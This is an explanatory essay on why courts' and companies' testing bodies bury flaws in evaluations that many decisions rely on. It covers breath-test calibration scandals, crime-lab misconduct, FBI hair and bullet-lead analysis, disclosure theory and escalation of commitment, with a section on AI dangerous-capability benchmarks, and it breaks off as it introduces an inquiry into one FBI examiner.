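# Why organizations bury flaws in evaluations that many decisions rely on

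## What it means to rely on one evaluation, and to bury its flaws

Courts, regulators and companies often settle many questions with one test. If the test turns out to be flawed, all of those answers come into doubt, and the organization that runs the test has to decide whom to tell.

In June 2011, for example, Massachusetts began using a new machine, the Draeger Alcotest 9510, to measure the alcohol in drivers' breath. Four scientists in a state police unit, the Office of Alcohol Testing, certified every machine once a year, and until 2015 courts admitted the readings without question. Until September 2014 the office had no written procedure for its checks. Its scientists ticked boxes on worksheets and learned the rest by "word of mouth around the lab". The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, in *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), held that the office's conduct had violated the rights of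 about 27,000 defendants. Lindsey Hallinan had a reading of 0.23 percent, almost three times the legal limit of 0.08. Her lawyer told her the reading made her case unwinnable, so she gave up her defense and lost her license for two years.

An evaluation is a test or measurement procedure whose result other people use to decide something. Examples include breath tests and tests of whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. A method flaw is a defect in the procedure itself, so it can affect every result, unlike a mislabeled sample, which affects one case. Reliance is how many decisions depend on an evaluation and how much those decisions matter. Hallinan's one reading influenced her lawyer's advice, her plea and the court's order. An error cascade occurs when one flaw affects all the decisions that used the flawed result.

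A material flaw is one large enough that it could have changed a decision. New Jersey used an older model of the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine. To calibrate it, a technician heats an alcohol solution to 34 degrees Celsius, the temperature of human breath, and the machine reads the vapor. An independent thermometer has to confirm the temperature to within 0.2 degrees. According to expert testimony reported by Courthouse News Service, an error of one degree could put a reading off by 7 percent. Correcting for an error that size could bring a reading of 0.083 below the limit of 0.08, but not a reading of 0.23.

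Hallinan, though, won the right to withdraw her plea despite her reading of 0.23. The court asked whether the misconduct had influenced her choice to plead, and did not require her to show that the reading was wrong.

### Method flaws and misconduct

New Jersey's written procedure for calibrating breath-testing machines was sound, but prosecutors charged Marc Dennis, a state police coordinator who calibrated machines in five counties, with skipping the thermometer check and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. The alleged misconduct was one person's, but 20,667 people had given breath samples on machines he calibrated. In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that results from any machine calibrated without the check were inadmissible. The state had argued that the machine's other safeguards made the thermometer redundant. The court disagreed,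 partly because the manufacturer had made and calibrated the remaining temperature probes.

One person's misconduct can affect many decisions when that person handles many cases or does a job on which everyone else's results depend. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the Hinton drug laboratory in Massachusetts, reported positive results for samples she had not tested. Sonja Farak, a chemist at another state laboratory, consumed drugs that police had sent in for testing. The state's high court dismissed more than 21,000 drug convictions because of Dookhan and another 16,000 because of Farak, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General.

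Case files usually carry the analyst's name, so a review of misconduct can be limited to that analyst's cases. A review of a flawed method has to cover every laboratory that used it, including those that never employed a dishonest chemist. John Morgan found both kinds of problem in his study of 732 cases from a registry of exonerations, which appears in the National Institute of Justice's *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023). Almost all the fingerprint errors involved fraud or uncertified examiners who broke basic standards. In hair comparison, where the FBI later reviewed its own examiners' testimony, most of the faulty testimony had met the standards of its day.

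### Laboratories, prosecutors and final judgments

A crime laboratory examines physical evidence such as drugs, blood, fingerprints and bullets for police, prosecutors and courts. In 2020, the United States had 326 publicly funded crime laboratories and laboratory systems, which received 3.3 million requests that year (Brooks, 2023, *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020*). Nine in ten were accredited, meaning an outside body had assessed their policies, procedures and technical competence and rechecks them periodically. A laboratory can be accredited for one kind of work and not for another, and following an accepted practice does not make that practice valid.

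American prosecutors must give the defense any material evidence that favors the accused. The US Supreme Court established this duty in *Brady v. Maryland* in 1963 and later extended it to evidence known only to the police or others working for the prosecution. Prosecutors are therefore responsible for disclosing documents that a laboratory may hold. In Massachusetts, prosecutors requested breath-test records on a form designed by the testing office. The form had four checkboxes, and the office demanded a court order for anything else. So prosecutors assured a judge that they had disclosed everything when they had not.

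Once the time for appeal has passed, courts treat a judgment as final. Witnesses forget or die, evidence goes missing, victims want the matter to end, and each reopened case takes time from a new one. So the law sets deadlines and puts the burden on the person who wants the case reopened. New Jersey's deadline for cases like Cassidy's was five years, but its high court relaxed it because the state had taken about a year to notify the people affected.

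Even a successful challenge to a test may not undo a conviction. Massachusetts defendants no longer have to prove the office's misconduct, but the Boston Bar Association's *Breath Test Litigation Update* explains that they must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty if they had known about it. A driver who gets a breath reading thrown out can still be convicted based on the officers' observations, as a defense lawyer told WHYY in *20,000 DWI cases cast in doubt by N.J. Supreme Court ruling*.

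### Five ways of burying a flaw

Burying a flaw means failing to tell the people who rely on an evaluation about a known or suspected flaw, even if nobody lies about it.

The plainest way to bury flaws is to conceal them actively. A judge ordered the Massachusetts office to produce every worksheet from its annual certifications. The office produced 1,976, eleven of which recorded a failed calibration, and withheld another 432 that recorded failures. When one of its scientists included a failed worksheet in a package of court documents, the supervisor insisted on removing it. The supervisor told investigators that the failures had no bearing on any case because every machine that drivers blew into had eventually passed. The state later conceded that the office had withheld the worksheets intentionally and that the worksheets favored the defense.

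An organization can bury a flaw simply by not telling anyone about it. In 2021, a toxicology laboratory at the University of Illinois Chicago discovered that it could not tell delta-9 THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, from another, legal form of THC. It did nothing to fix its methods, according to Injustice Watch's *Forensic Science Commission Criticizes UIC Lab*. Between 2016 and 2024, the laboratory tested samples in more than 2,200 cases, most of them impaired-driving investigations. As of March 2026, neither the university nor the prosecutors who had used the results had notified the people affected.

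An organization can also bury flaws by blaming one person or a few cases, which discloses something true but leaves the public to assume that the rest is sound. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General reported in *Inspector General Cunha Releases Hinton Drug Lab Report Finding Dookhan Acted Alone* (2014) that no other chemist at the Hinton laboratory had falsified results, and headlines called Dookhan the "sole bad actor." But the inspector general also blamed chronic negligence by managers and questioned 2,300 tests that other people had done, as the ABA Journal reported in *Convicted chemist 'sole bad actor' at Mass. crime lab*. These wider problems became public because an outside inspector published them, whereas a laboratory that reported only Dookhan's fraud would have buried them.

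Quietly retiring a method means that an organization stops using it and lets the old results stand. The FBI came close to this with bullet-lead analysis, in which examiners compared trace elements in a crime-scene bullet with those in a suspect's bullets. It used the technique in about 2,500 cases from the early 1980s to 2004 and gave it up for good in 2005, mainly because nobody could say how much a match meant. It announced this publicly in letters to some 300 agencies and to associations of prosecutors and defense lawyers. But two years later, *FBI's Forensic Test Full of Holes* (Solomon, 2007) reported that the laboratory had still not taken steps to alert the affected defendants or the courts. The FBI (2007) responded with a new round of letters and a request for trial transcripts. It eventually told prosecutors in 187 cases that its experts' testimony had gone beyond the science, according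 to the Innocence Project's *Three Freed, and FBI Continues to Review Ballistic Cases*.

The last way to bury flaws is to avoid looking for them. In a blind test, someone slips a sample with a known answer into routine work without telling the examiner, whereas in a declared test the examiner knows it is a test. Brooks found that 98 percent of American crime laboratories used declared tests in 2020 and 11 percent used blind ones. Blind tests are harder to arrange, so the low figure does not prove that laboratories would rather not know about their errors. The Illinois case is stronger evidence of avoidance. The university said that it could not compile a list of the cases in which its lead toxicologist had testified, but a public records request by Injustice Watch then turned up the toxicologist's own log, which listed 41 of them.

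### The stages of a flaw's life

A flaw's history can be divided into six stages, though some flaws never reach the last ones. The examples below come from the two Massachusetts scandals. The complaints at the Hinton laboratory are from the inspector general's account in GBH's *Report Dookhan Sole Bad Actor in Drug Lab Scandal* (2014).

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw introduced | A defective procedure or practice enters use | June 2011: breath machines go into service with no written calibration procedure |
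| First internal warning | Someone inside notices and speaks up | Chemists at Hinton complain repeatedly about Dookhan |
| Knowledge among managers | People with the power to act learn of the problem | Hinton supervisors tell the chemists that Dookhan's conduct is not their concern |
| Public admission | The organization, or the government behind it, concedes the flaw | August 2018: the state agrees that the breath-test office withheld 432 failed worksheets |
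| Notice to those affected | The people whose cases used the result hear about it | The state agrees to pay for letters to about 27,000 defendants |
| Remedy | Someone corrects or reopens the decisions | April 2023: the high court eases the way for defendants to withdraw their pleas |

The delays between stages matter more than the stages themselves. A judge found the early breath-test calibrations unreliable in February 2017, a year and a half before the state admitted the withholding, so a flaw can be exposed before it is admitted. In Illinois, one county prosecutor exonerated 18 people in January 2025, but more than a year later, others whose cases relied on the same laboratory had still heard nothing.

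### What rests on AI evaluations

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which test results require which safeguards, so a score can determine whether a model goes on sale and with what protections. The developer publishes a model's test results and its interpretation of them in a system card, also called a model card or model report. In a risk report, the developer uses the same kind of evidence to make a broader case about how much danger its models pose.

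Regulators and customers use these results too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) describes dangerous-capability tests as a key component of developers' commitments to the White House and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji et al., 2025) notes that test scores also appear in marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy debates. Yet many system cards omit basic details of how the developer ran the tests, as *STREAM* points out, which makes a flaw hard for an outsider to find.

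Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare models. One example is SWE-bench Verified, which is built from real software bugs. The grader is the person or program that marks the answers, and is often another AI model. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test answers, which lets the model recall an answer it could not have worked out.

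A wrong answer key or a grader that rejects correct answers is a method flaw because it distorts the score of every model that takes the test. Smaller flaws can matter too. Apollo Research, in *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), cited a finding by Anthropic that trivial changes, such as relabeling the options from (A) to (1), could move a score by about five percentage points. Whether five points matters depends on how close the score is to a threshold in a safety framework. On a test of dangerous capability, a flaw that lowers the score is more worrying than one that raises it, as contamination usually does, because an artificially low score can lead a developer to leave out a safeguard.

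Flaws can also spread between companies that use the same benchmark. To evaluate its o3 model, OpenAI took ProtocolQA, a benchmark from the research organization FutureHouse, and made its multiple-choice questions open-ended. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders cannot follow the changes without good documentation. A mistake in the original questions would pass to every developer that borrowed them, and rewriting the questions can add new mistakes.

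Here, giving notice of a flaw mostly means correcting a published document and telling the regulators and developers who used it, because no court holds a list of 27,000 names to notify. The remedy depends on how the developer released the model. A developer can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own computers, or withdraw it. If it has published the model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy, it often cannot undo the release.

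## First explanation: every decision that relies on a test makes its flaws costlier to admit

The more decisions rest on a test, the more there is to reopen when someone admits a flaw in it, which would make the flaw harder to admit. On this view, organizations bury flaws to protect themselves, and nobody involved has to be unusually dishonest. Suppose a laboratory manager learns that a calibration method is unsound. Admitting it in the first month might mean an apology and a few repeated tests. Admitting it after five years could mean thousands of letters, court hearings, and questions about why the laboratory had not noticed sooner.

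This argument has a gap, because hiding a flaw also becomes more dangerous as reliance grows. A cover-up that affects 10,000 people causes a bigger scandal than one that affects 100. The argument only works if the damage from admitting a flaw grows faster than the expected damage from getting caught.

### A model of the choice

A small model with invented numbers illustrates when that happens. Amounts are in millions of dollars and include the dollar value of damage to a reputation or career.

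Admitting the flaw costs R + cN, where R is a fixed loss of reputation, c is the cost of each reopened decision, and N is the number of decisions that relied on the test. Let R be $2 million and c be $10,000.

Concealing the flaw costs nothing unless someone exposes it while the manager is still in the job. If that happens, the manager pays m times what admission would have cost, because people punish a cover-up more harshly than a mistake. But one person can only lose so much, such as a job, a pension and a professional reputation. L is the most the manager can lose. The expected cost of concealment is therefore:

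q × (the smaller of m(R + cN) and L)

Here q is the chance of exposure during the manager's time in the job. Suppose m is 3, L is 20, the chance of exposure is 10 percent a year, and the manager stays for four years. The chance of avoiding exposure for all four years is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, so q is about 0.344.

| Decisions (N) | Cost of admitting | Expected cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
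|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.1 | Admit |
| 400 | 6.0 | 6.2 | Admit |
| 488 | 6.9 | 6.9 | About equal |
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 6.9 | Conceal |

With 100 decisions, admitting the flaw costs slightly less than hiding it. With 1,000, admitting it costs $12 million. The penalty for hiding it would be $36 million, but the manager can lose only $20 million, and a 34.4 percent chance of losing that much is an expected cost of $6.9 million. Hiding the flaw becomes cheaper at about 488 decisions. Beyond that point, each further decision adds $10,000 to the cost of admitting the flaw and nothing to the expected cost of hiding it.

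Without the limit L, concealing the flaw leads to a loss of q × m × (R + cN), or 1.03 × (R + cN), while admitting it leads to a loss of R + cN. N cancels out of the comparison, so the loss from admission is about 3 percent smaller whether the test has influenced ten decisions or ten million. Greater reliance on the test therefore encourages concealment only when the concealer's own loss is limited.

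It is reasonable to cap the manager's loss from admitting a flaw at 20, the same as the cap on the loss from hiding one, but this does not change the point at which the manager switches from admitting to hiding. The loss from admitting would stop rising at 1,800 decisions, where it reaches 20, and a certain loss of 20 is still worse than a one-in-three chance of the same loss.

The model holds N fixed, but people keep making decisions with a flawed test while the flaw stays hidden. Suppose N starts at 100 and grows by 250 a year. Any later exposure would then involve more cases than the manager first hid, which raises the expected cost of concealment at the outset from 3.1 to about 6.5. Admission still costs 3, so a manager who looks ahead should admit the flaw at once. But suppose this manager stays silent and a successor arrives two years later, when N is 600. Admission now costs 8 and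 concealment 6.9. Growth therefore strengthens the case for admitting a flaw early but weakens the case for admitting it late. The manager's calculation leaves out any effect on the people whose cases are decided in the meantime.

The model also leaves out conscience, legal duties and the credit people may earn for candor. It assumes that the manager knows the flaw is real and estimates the costs correctly. It treats the chance of exposure as fixed, although exposure becomes more likely as N grows, because thousands of affected people can share the cost of lawyers and experts.

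### Why outsiders do not see through silence

One might expect people who rely on a test to treat silence about its flaws as bad news, and economists have an argument that such silence should not last. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and an employer who can check any transcript a student chooses to show. If only students above 3.8 show theirs, the silent students average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by showing theirs too. The remaining silent students then average 2.45, so those above 2.45 also show their transcripts. This continues until only the weakest student has nothing to gain by doing so.

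Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) asks why company managers still withhold news that would move the share price. One of its explanations is that some managers have no news and cannot prove that they have none. Suppose half the students in the example have lost their transcripts. The employer cannot tell them apart from students who are hiding bad grades. Those who lost their transcripts have ordinary grades, which raises the average of the silent group, so a student with a 2.3 now does better by staying silent.

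The collapse stops at a grade average of about 2.83, where a student does equally well by showing or hiding the transcript. Everyone below that who still has a transcript hides it. If only a tenth of the students had lost their transcripts, the cutoff would fall to about 2.48, because the employer would be more suspicious of students who didn't show one.

A testing office can benefit from the same uncertainty. An office that has found a serious flaw may send courts the same certificates as an office that has found none. Judges cannot tell the two offices apart, so the first gets some of the trust that the second deserves. An organization that rarely checks its own work can hide a known flaw even more easily, because outsiders do not expect it to know about its flaws.

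Dye's explanation shows how silence can last, but it does not predict that more reliance will bring more silence. Smith shows that when the possible values follow a bell curve, widening the spread does not change the probability of disclosure. Good news and bad news both become more important, and the effects cancel out, much as N cancels out in the model without L. Smith also notes that real managers disclose bad news more often than such theories predict. They may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits if the news comes out late.

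### Why changing course can look worse than carrying on

Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989) argued in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* that people may also persist with a bad choice because reversing it would reveal that their original judgment was poor.

Suppose, in another invented example, that half of all laboratory managers are skilled. Skilled managers pick a sound test 90 percent of the time, and unskilled ones 50 percent of the time. A manager picks a test and later learns privately that it is flawed. If the manager drops it, the employer learns that the choice was wrong. Only one in six managers who choose wrongly is skilled, so the employer's estimate of the chance that this manager is skilled falls from 50 to 17 percent. If the manager keeps the test, and others in the same position would too, the employer learns nothing and the estimate stays at 50 percent. The manager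 will keep the flawed test if that difference in reputation matters more to the manager's career than the benefit of a better test.

This mechanism protects the person who made the original choice. A new manager can blame a predecessor and start again, so a change of leadership should expose flaws. In the cost model, by contrast, a successor who inherits 600 decisions based on the test has more reason to hide the flaw than the first manager had.

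### How the Massachusetts records came to light

The judgments in the Massachusetts breath-test litigation describe how the Office of Alcohol Testing, whose work thousands of cases relied on, handled evidence of a flaw. When a machine failed its annual calibration, a scientist set it aside, put the unfinished worksheet in its folder and tried again later. After a second failure, the office sent the machine to the manufacturer. The office kept the worksheets from failed calibrations but had a policy of not handing them over. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court explained that the office's scientists usually didn't have to testify at trials because its sworn certificates were used instead.

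Challenging this system was too expensive for most drivers. Hallinan's lawyer did not think a trial would be "cost effective or reasonable." But in 2015 the state's high court allowed defendants to challenge the science behind an earlier Alcotest, and other courts then combined 535 cases about the newer Alcotest 9510. Another two to three thousand cases waited for the outcome. According to the Massachusetts Trial Court's *Commonwealth v. Ananias*, the defendants in the combined cases had eight lead lawyers and more than $350,000 in public funds. Here, the number of people affected did make the test's flaws more likely to be exposed.

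Judge Robert Brennan heard ten days of testimony and ruled in February 2017 that the machine and its software were sound. The flaw was in how the office had calibrated the machines before it adopted a written procedure. During the hearing, the defense also found fifteen results that the machines should have rejected because their two alcohol sensors disagreed too much. Inspectors then checked 90 of the state's roughly 350 machines, and none had the correct setting for that comparison. The manufacturer blamed its own programmers. Brennan called the situation "mystifying and disturbing" but concluded it did not make the machines unreliable.

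Brennan excluded the earlier results but let prosecutors try to show, case by case, that a particular machine had been properly calibrated. This exception helped expose the office because prosecutors began calling its scientists to testify about individual machines. At one such hearing, in Taunton on August 2, 2017, another judge found that the office had not disclosed worksheets showing that the machine had failed calibration tests.

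The defense already suspected this. It had filed a public records request and received far more worksheets than the office had given the court. In his January 2019 decision, Brennan credited the discovery to Thomas Workman, a lawyer who served as the defense's computer forensics expert. He praised Workman's persistence but did not believe all of his testimony. Hallinan's lawyers attached the decision to Erkan and Bernard's *Application for Direct Appellate Review* (2022).

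Insurance Journal (2017) reported that by late August, prosecutors had stopped using breath tests at trial and defense lawyers were saying publicly that about 400 documents were missing. On August 31, the defense received the 432 withheld worksheets and about 10,000 other documents. It received about 30,000 more in December.

Only eleven of the worksheets that the office gave the court recorded a failure, or about one in 180. With the withheld ones included, the share was nearly one in five. After a failure, the office repeated the calibration or sent the machine for repair, so this does not mean that a fifth of drivers got wrong readings. But the withheld worksheets would have given defense lawyers much more to ask about at the hearing, where Brennan had fully believed the office's supervising scientist, Melissa O'Meara. The office had also failed to produce a quality assurance manual with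 its calibration requirements. Brennan later wrote that nobody could determine in hindsight how much this evidence would have changed his view of the office's methods.

The state agreed to give up most breath-test evidence from June 2011 onward but wanted the exclusion to end on August 31, 2017, when it had handed over the worksheets. The defendants wanted it to last until the office was accredited. Brennan chose a point in between, ending the exclusion once the office had filed a strong application for accreditation, adopted rules on disclosing evidence, trained its staff in those rules and posted the documents online. The Massachusetts Trial Court (2019) noted that prosecutors could still argue that individual tests were reliable in the most serious cases, such as drunk-driving deaths. Brennan found that the office had met his conditions by April 18, 2019.

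Hallinan had not been part of the combined litigation. When she asked to withdraw her plea, Brennan agreed that the office's conduct was egregious, but he turned her down because she could not connect it to her own case and he lacked the authority to presume a connection. The high court, which had that authority, ruled in April 2023 that anyone convicted with the help of an Alcotest 9510 reading from June 1, 2011, through April 18, 2019, could rely on a presumption of egregious government misconduct. It also held that people who won a new trial should generally not receive a harsher sentence than before. Hallinan could not count on that protection, because her original sentence had been more lenient than the law allowed.

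The 27,000 figure is roughly the number of people the state notified because their cases had ended badly for them after a breath test between June 2011 and August 2017. It is not a count of wrong readings or wrongful convictions. The high court's presumption covers almost 20 more months of tests, so the number who could benefit may be higher. But not everyone who applies succeeds. In *Commonwealth vs. D.H* (2025), the Massachusetts Appeals Court refused a new trial to a man who had pleaded guilty in March 2017.

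### Fear of reopened cases, or habit?

Some of the office's behavior looks like self-protection. State investigators found that it had an unwritten policy apparently meant to "minimize disclosure," the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported. According to Boston 25 News' *25 Investigates*, they also found that the office knew about some invalid tests and told local police as early as 2013, but did not tell prosecutors, who had the legal duty to inform defendants, until two years later.

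The state did admit to a smaller problem. According to CBS News' *State*, a 2015 review of 39,000 breath tests found that improper calibration had invalidated fewer than 150, and the public safety department blamed the people operating the machines. So the state was willing to reopen a small number of cases while its testing office held records that cast doubt on thousands. This is the expected pattern if flaws become harder to admit as more decisions rely on a test. But the department that published the review may not have known about the worksheets, so the contrast does not show that anyone weighed the consequences of admitting each problem.

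The office also had a practical reason to dread reopened cases. As long as courts accepted its certificates, its four scientists rarely had to appear in breath-test trials. Every successful challenge threatened to bring them to court, which would have taken up their time. But most of the other burdens of reopening cases fell on prosecutors, courts and defendants, and an office has less reason to fear a large number of cases when others bear more of the burden.

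The timing is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The high court found that the office had withheld favorable evidence since at least June 2011, when the new machines had just entered service and few cases depended on them. In March 2013, long before the combined litigation, a judge ordered the office to turn over all its information about the testing and repair of one police department's machine. The office left out a report that was in the machine's file. It followed much the same practice throughout. If fear of reopening thousands of cases had driven the secrecy, the office should have been more open at the start and become more guarded as the cases accumulated.

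A defender of the cost model could reply that the office already had many past cases to protect in 2011, because it had certified older machines for years, and that it may have foreseen how many more would follow. The first point is plausible, but the judgments do not record how the office handled calibration failures in the older machines. The second is weaker, because a manager who expects the number of cases to grow has more reason to admit a flaw early.

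Brennan's 2019 decision and *Hallinan* both quote the state investigators, who blamed the withholding on an insular culture that was "reflexively guarded." Neither attributes it to fear of reopened cases. Brennan also found that the office had failed to produce the worksheets because it had no formal policy on disclosing evidence. This seems to conflict with the state's concession that the office withheld them intentionally. Both can be true if the scientists knew what they were leaving out but did so from habit, without a plan to protect past convictions.

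Habit does not explain everything. Dye described a manager who says nothing, but the office falsely told the court that it had produced every worksheet. Still, the crime laboratory's lawyer passed the judge's order to O'Meara and took no part in collecting the documents, so nobody with legal training checked her idea of what counted. The court also received eleven failed worksheets, which suggests a careless process, since someone determined to hide every failure would presumably have removed them.

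The theory of Kanodia and colleagues only partly fits. O'Meara took charge in June 2011 and inherited an office without written procedures, so she could have blamed her predecessors. She began to fix the problem, and the office issued its first written protocols in September 2012. But she never announced that the earlier calibrations had lacked a proper procedure. Instead, she and a colleague told the court that the old worksheets were equivalent to written protocols, a claim Brennan rejected. By then she had supervised the old system for three years and had her own record to defend.

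The consequences match the model's assumption of a limited personal loss more closely. The state fired O'Meara in October 2017, within days of the investigators' report, and put another official in charge of the office. The state paid for the letters to defendants, and the courts took on the new hearings. For O'Meara, losing her job would have been much the same penalty whether the office's conduct affected 500 cases or 27,000. Still, a limited loss shows only that she could have benefited from concealment. She told investigators that she left out the failed worksheets because they had no bearing on any case, a reason unrelated to avoiding a loss.

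## Second explanation: the people responsible believe the method works

People who defend a flawed test may think it is sound. When Melissa O'Meara told investigators that the failed breath-test worksheets had no bearing on any case, she may have believed it. An examiner who has used a technique for 20 years tends to take a critic's objection as a misunderstanding, and few people feel obliged to warn others about a flaw they don't believe exists. On this view, most defenders of flawed tests are sincere, and they bury flaws without calculating how an admission would harm them.

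If this explanation is right, we would expect defenders to teach the technique openly, stand by it even after they retire, and change their practice once they see evidence of their own mistakes. Someone who privately doubted the technique would have reason to avoid drawing attention to it. The FBI's hair examiners are a good case to check because several later explained publicly what they had believed.

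### Standing by a bad choice

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action, often because one chose it. Barry Staw published the classic experiment in 1976. Students played an executive at a struggling company who had to give $10 million of development money to one of two divisions. Half then read that over the next five years their division had kept losing money while the other recovered, and half read the opposite. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the divisions however they liked. Other students did the same task, except that someone else had made the first choice.

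*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had picked a division and watched it fail gave it 64.8 percent of the new money on average (about $13 million), compared with 46 percent (about $9.2 million) from students whose division had succeeded. Students who inherited a failing choice gave it far less than those who had made it themselves. None of the students had a real job to protect, so pride alone may be enough to make people defend a bad decision.

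Later evidence is mixed. A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues found that people persisted more when they were responsible for the original decision, had already spent more on it, or had more experience and confidence. Whether other people would publicly evaluate the decision made little difference. That result fits an explanation based on pride better than one based on the concern for reputation that Kanodia and colleagues described.

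But several attempts to repeat Staw's result have failed. Armstrong and colleagues moved the task to advertising and product design and found no escalation in five of seven comparisons. They also pointed out that Staw's students had too little information to know which division was the better investment, so their choices can't be called mistakes. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers gave Staw's scenario to 365 people in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021). Participants put more money into whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. A larger replication project, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. The effect of personal responsibility is probably real in some settings, but it is too unreliable to explain decades of silence without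 other evidence.

### How confidence grows without accuracy

A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether it rained, but a forensic examiner usually never finds out who left a hair at a crime scene. The verdict is a poor check on the examiner's conclusion, because the jury has heard the examiner's own testimony as well as other evidence.

Suppose an examiner compares hairs in 100 cases (the numbers are invented). In 80, the hair is the suspect's, and the examiner correctly reports a match. In the other 20, the hair came from someone else, but the method is crude and the examiner reports a match in 10 of them. The police had other reasons to suspect these people, so juries convict most of the 90. A better examiner, who wrongly matched only one of the 20, would report 81 matches, and juries would convict most of those suspects too. Both examiners would grow more confident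 with every case without learning which matches were wrong. Blind tests could expose such errors, but few laboratories use them.

### What the FBI's hair examiners told juries

Before DNA testing, hair was one of the few traces that could connect a suspect to a crime scene. An examiner took about 50 hairs from a known person and compared them under a microscope with a hair from the scene, checking more than 20 features. This could rule a person out and tell human hair from animal hair. It was much harder to say what a match meant, because nobody knew how many people shared a given set of features. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Paredes and colleagues, 2023) explains that hairs from one head differ from each other, and hairs from two people can look the same.

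The size of the sample made coincidental matches more likely. Ideally, an examiner would find every feature of the crime-scene hair in a single hair from the suspect, but examiners could also match it against the range of features in the whole sample. If a stranger's hair had a 1 percent chance of resembling any given hair from the suspect, and the chances were independent, the probability that it would resemble at least one of 50 would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. Hairs from one head are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but examiners had no way of calculating it.

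Barry Gaudette, a prominent researcher on hair comparison, held as early as 1976 that an examiner should call someone only a possible source of a hair. That left jurors wondering whether the hair could have come from ten people or ten million, and many FBI examiners gave them an answer anyway. Wisconsin Watch describes three kinds of overstatement that reviewers later found. The courtroom examples below come from The Independent's *FBI Lab's woes cast a growing shadow*, a reprint of a 2012 Washington Post investigation.

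| Overstatement | Example | Why it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linking a hair to one person and excluding everyone else | An FBI-trained examiner in Oklahoma City testified that confusing two people's hairs would be impossible | Different people can have hairs that look identical under a microscope |
| Giving a probability | An FBI agent in a Tennessee death-penalty case put the chance that the hair was someone else's at one in 4,500 or 5,000 | Nobody had measured how common the features were |
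| Using experience as a statistic | An FBI agent in Indiana testified to having failed to tell two people's hair apart only once in 1,500 cases | Examiners kept no database and compared only the hairs in each case |

Another problem with the claim about 1,500 cases is that its figure left out the mistakes jurors needed to know about. An examiner can count a coincidental match only by knowing that the two hairs came from different people. If a stranger's hair happened to look like the suspect's, the examiner would report a match and remember the case as a success.

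Arnold Melnikoff, who ran Montana's state crime laboratory, testified at the 1987 trial of Jimmy Ray Bromgard for the rape of a child. He said that head hairs from different people had looked alike in about one in 100 of his cases, and that the same was true of pubic hairs. He multiplied the two figures and told the jury that the chance of a coincidence was less than one in 10,000. The multiplication is valid only if the two kinds of resemblance are independent, which nobody had established, and his starting figures came from memory. Bromgard served more than 15 years before DNA tests cleared him in 2002.

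### What the examiners believed

Morris Clark led the FBI's hair unit when it began training state and local examiners in 1973. Decades after retiring, he still defended the work and said he had long believed that examiners could trace a hair to a particular person with high probability. FBI trainees spent a year comparing hairs side by side before they handled real cases. The Independent reports that this training convinced them they could tell people's hairs apart much as anyone can tell faces apart. Alan Robillard, who led the unit from 1988 to 1990, said its experts had been trying to explain their confidence in ordinary language, without meaning to mislead.

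The FBI also taught the technique to between 600 and 1,000 state and local examiners, which would have been strange if its own staff thought the method was worthless. When Bromgard sued Melnikoff, Melnikoff argued in his defense that he had done what the FBI taught him. An Oregon examiner who had taken the same course agreed that instructors had told students to rely on their own experience and had not warned them against using probabilities.

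Four people led the hair unit between 1973 and 1990, and the testimony survived each change of leader. Belief in the method, passed on through the unit's training, explains this better than pride in a personal decision, because each new leader could have blamed a predecessor.

There is also evidence that the examiners knew more than they told juries. Their written reports included a warning that hair comparison could not positively identify anyone. Joyce Gilchrist, the Oklahoma City examiner, copied that warning into her notes at an FBI course in 1981. She also wrote down a way around it, which was to tell jurors that in the examiner's experience, hairs from different people rarely looked alike. Robillard said he used to wait for defense lawyers to ask whether he had compared everyone's hair with everyone else's, and he could not remember any who did.

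Cole and colleagues report that by 2018, reviewers had found overstatements in 93 percent of the FBI trial transcripts they checked but in only about half of the written reports. Part of the gap may exist because testimony is longer and harder to script, or because the cases that went to trial differed from those that ended in pleas. But many examiners apparently knew how to describe a match cautiously and stopped doing so in court. They may have seen the warning as a formality and trusted their own eyes. It is easier to believe that they were sincere about the value of hair comparison than about the numbers.

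The FBI's response to criticism fits the same pattern. At a symposium the FBI hosted in 1985, its senior representatives accepted that hair could not uniquely identify a person but still thought it could be strong evidence. Peter DeForest, a forensic scientist, warned there that examiners were writing cautious reports and then citing thousands of past comparisons in court. The FBI adopted no formal guidance afterward. After a complaint in 1991 about an examiner's use of "perfect match," managers advised against the phrase. When the judge in the O.J. Simpson trial barred an FBI examiner from saying "match" in 1995, the unit chief told examiners to stop using that word too. Managers treated the problem as one of vocabulary, as people might if they thought the comparison itself was sound.

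### An inquiry into one examiner

Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI chemist, began documenting problems elsewhere in the laboratory in the late 1980s. He filed more than 200 complaints with managers and later with the Justice Department's inspector general, according to Forensic Legibility's *case 057*. The inspector general published a 517-page report in April 1997, and a Justice Department task force reviewed cases handled by the examiners the report criticized. For hair comparison, the inquiry focused on one examiner, Michael Malone.

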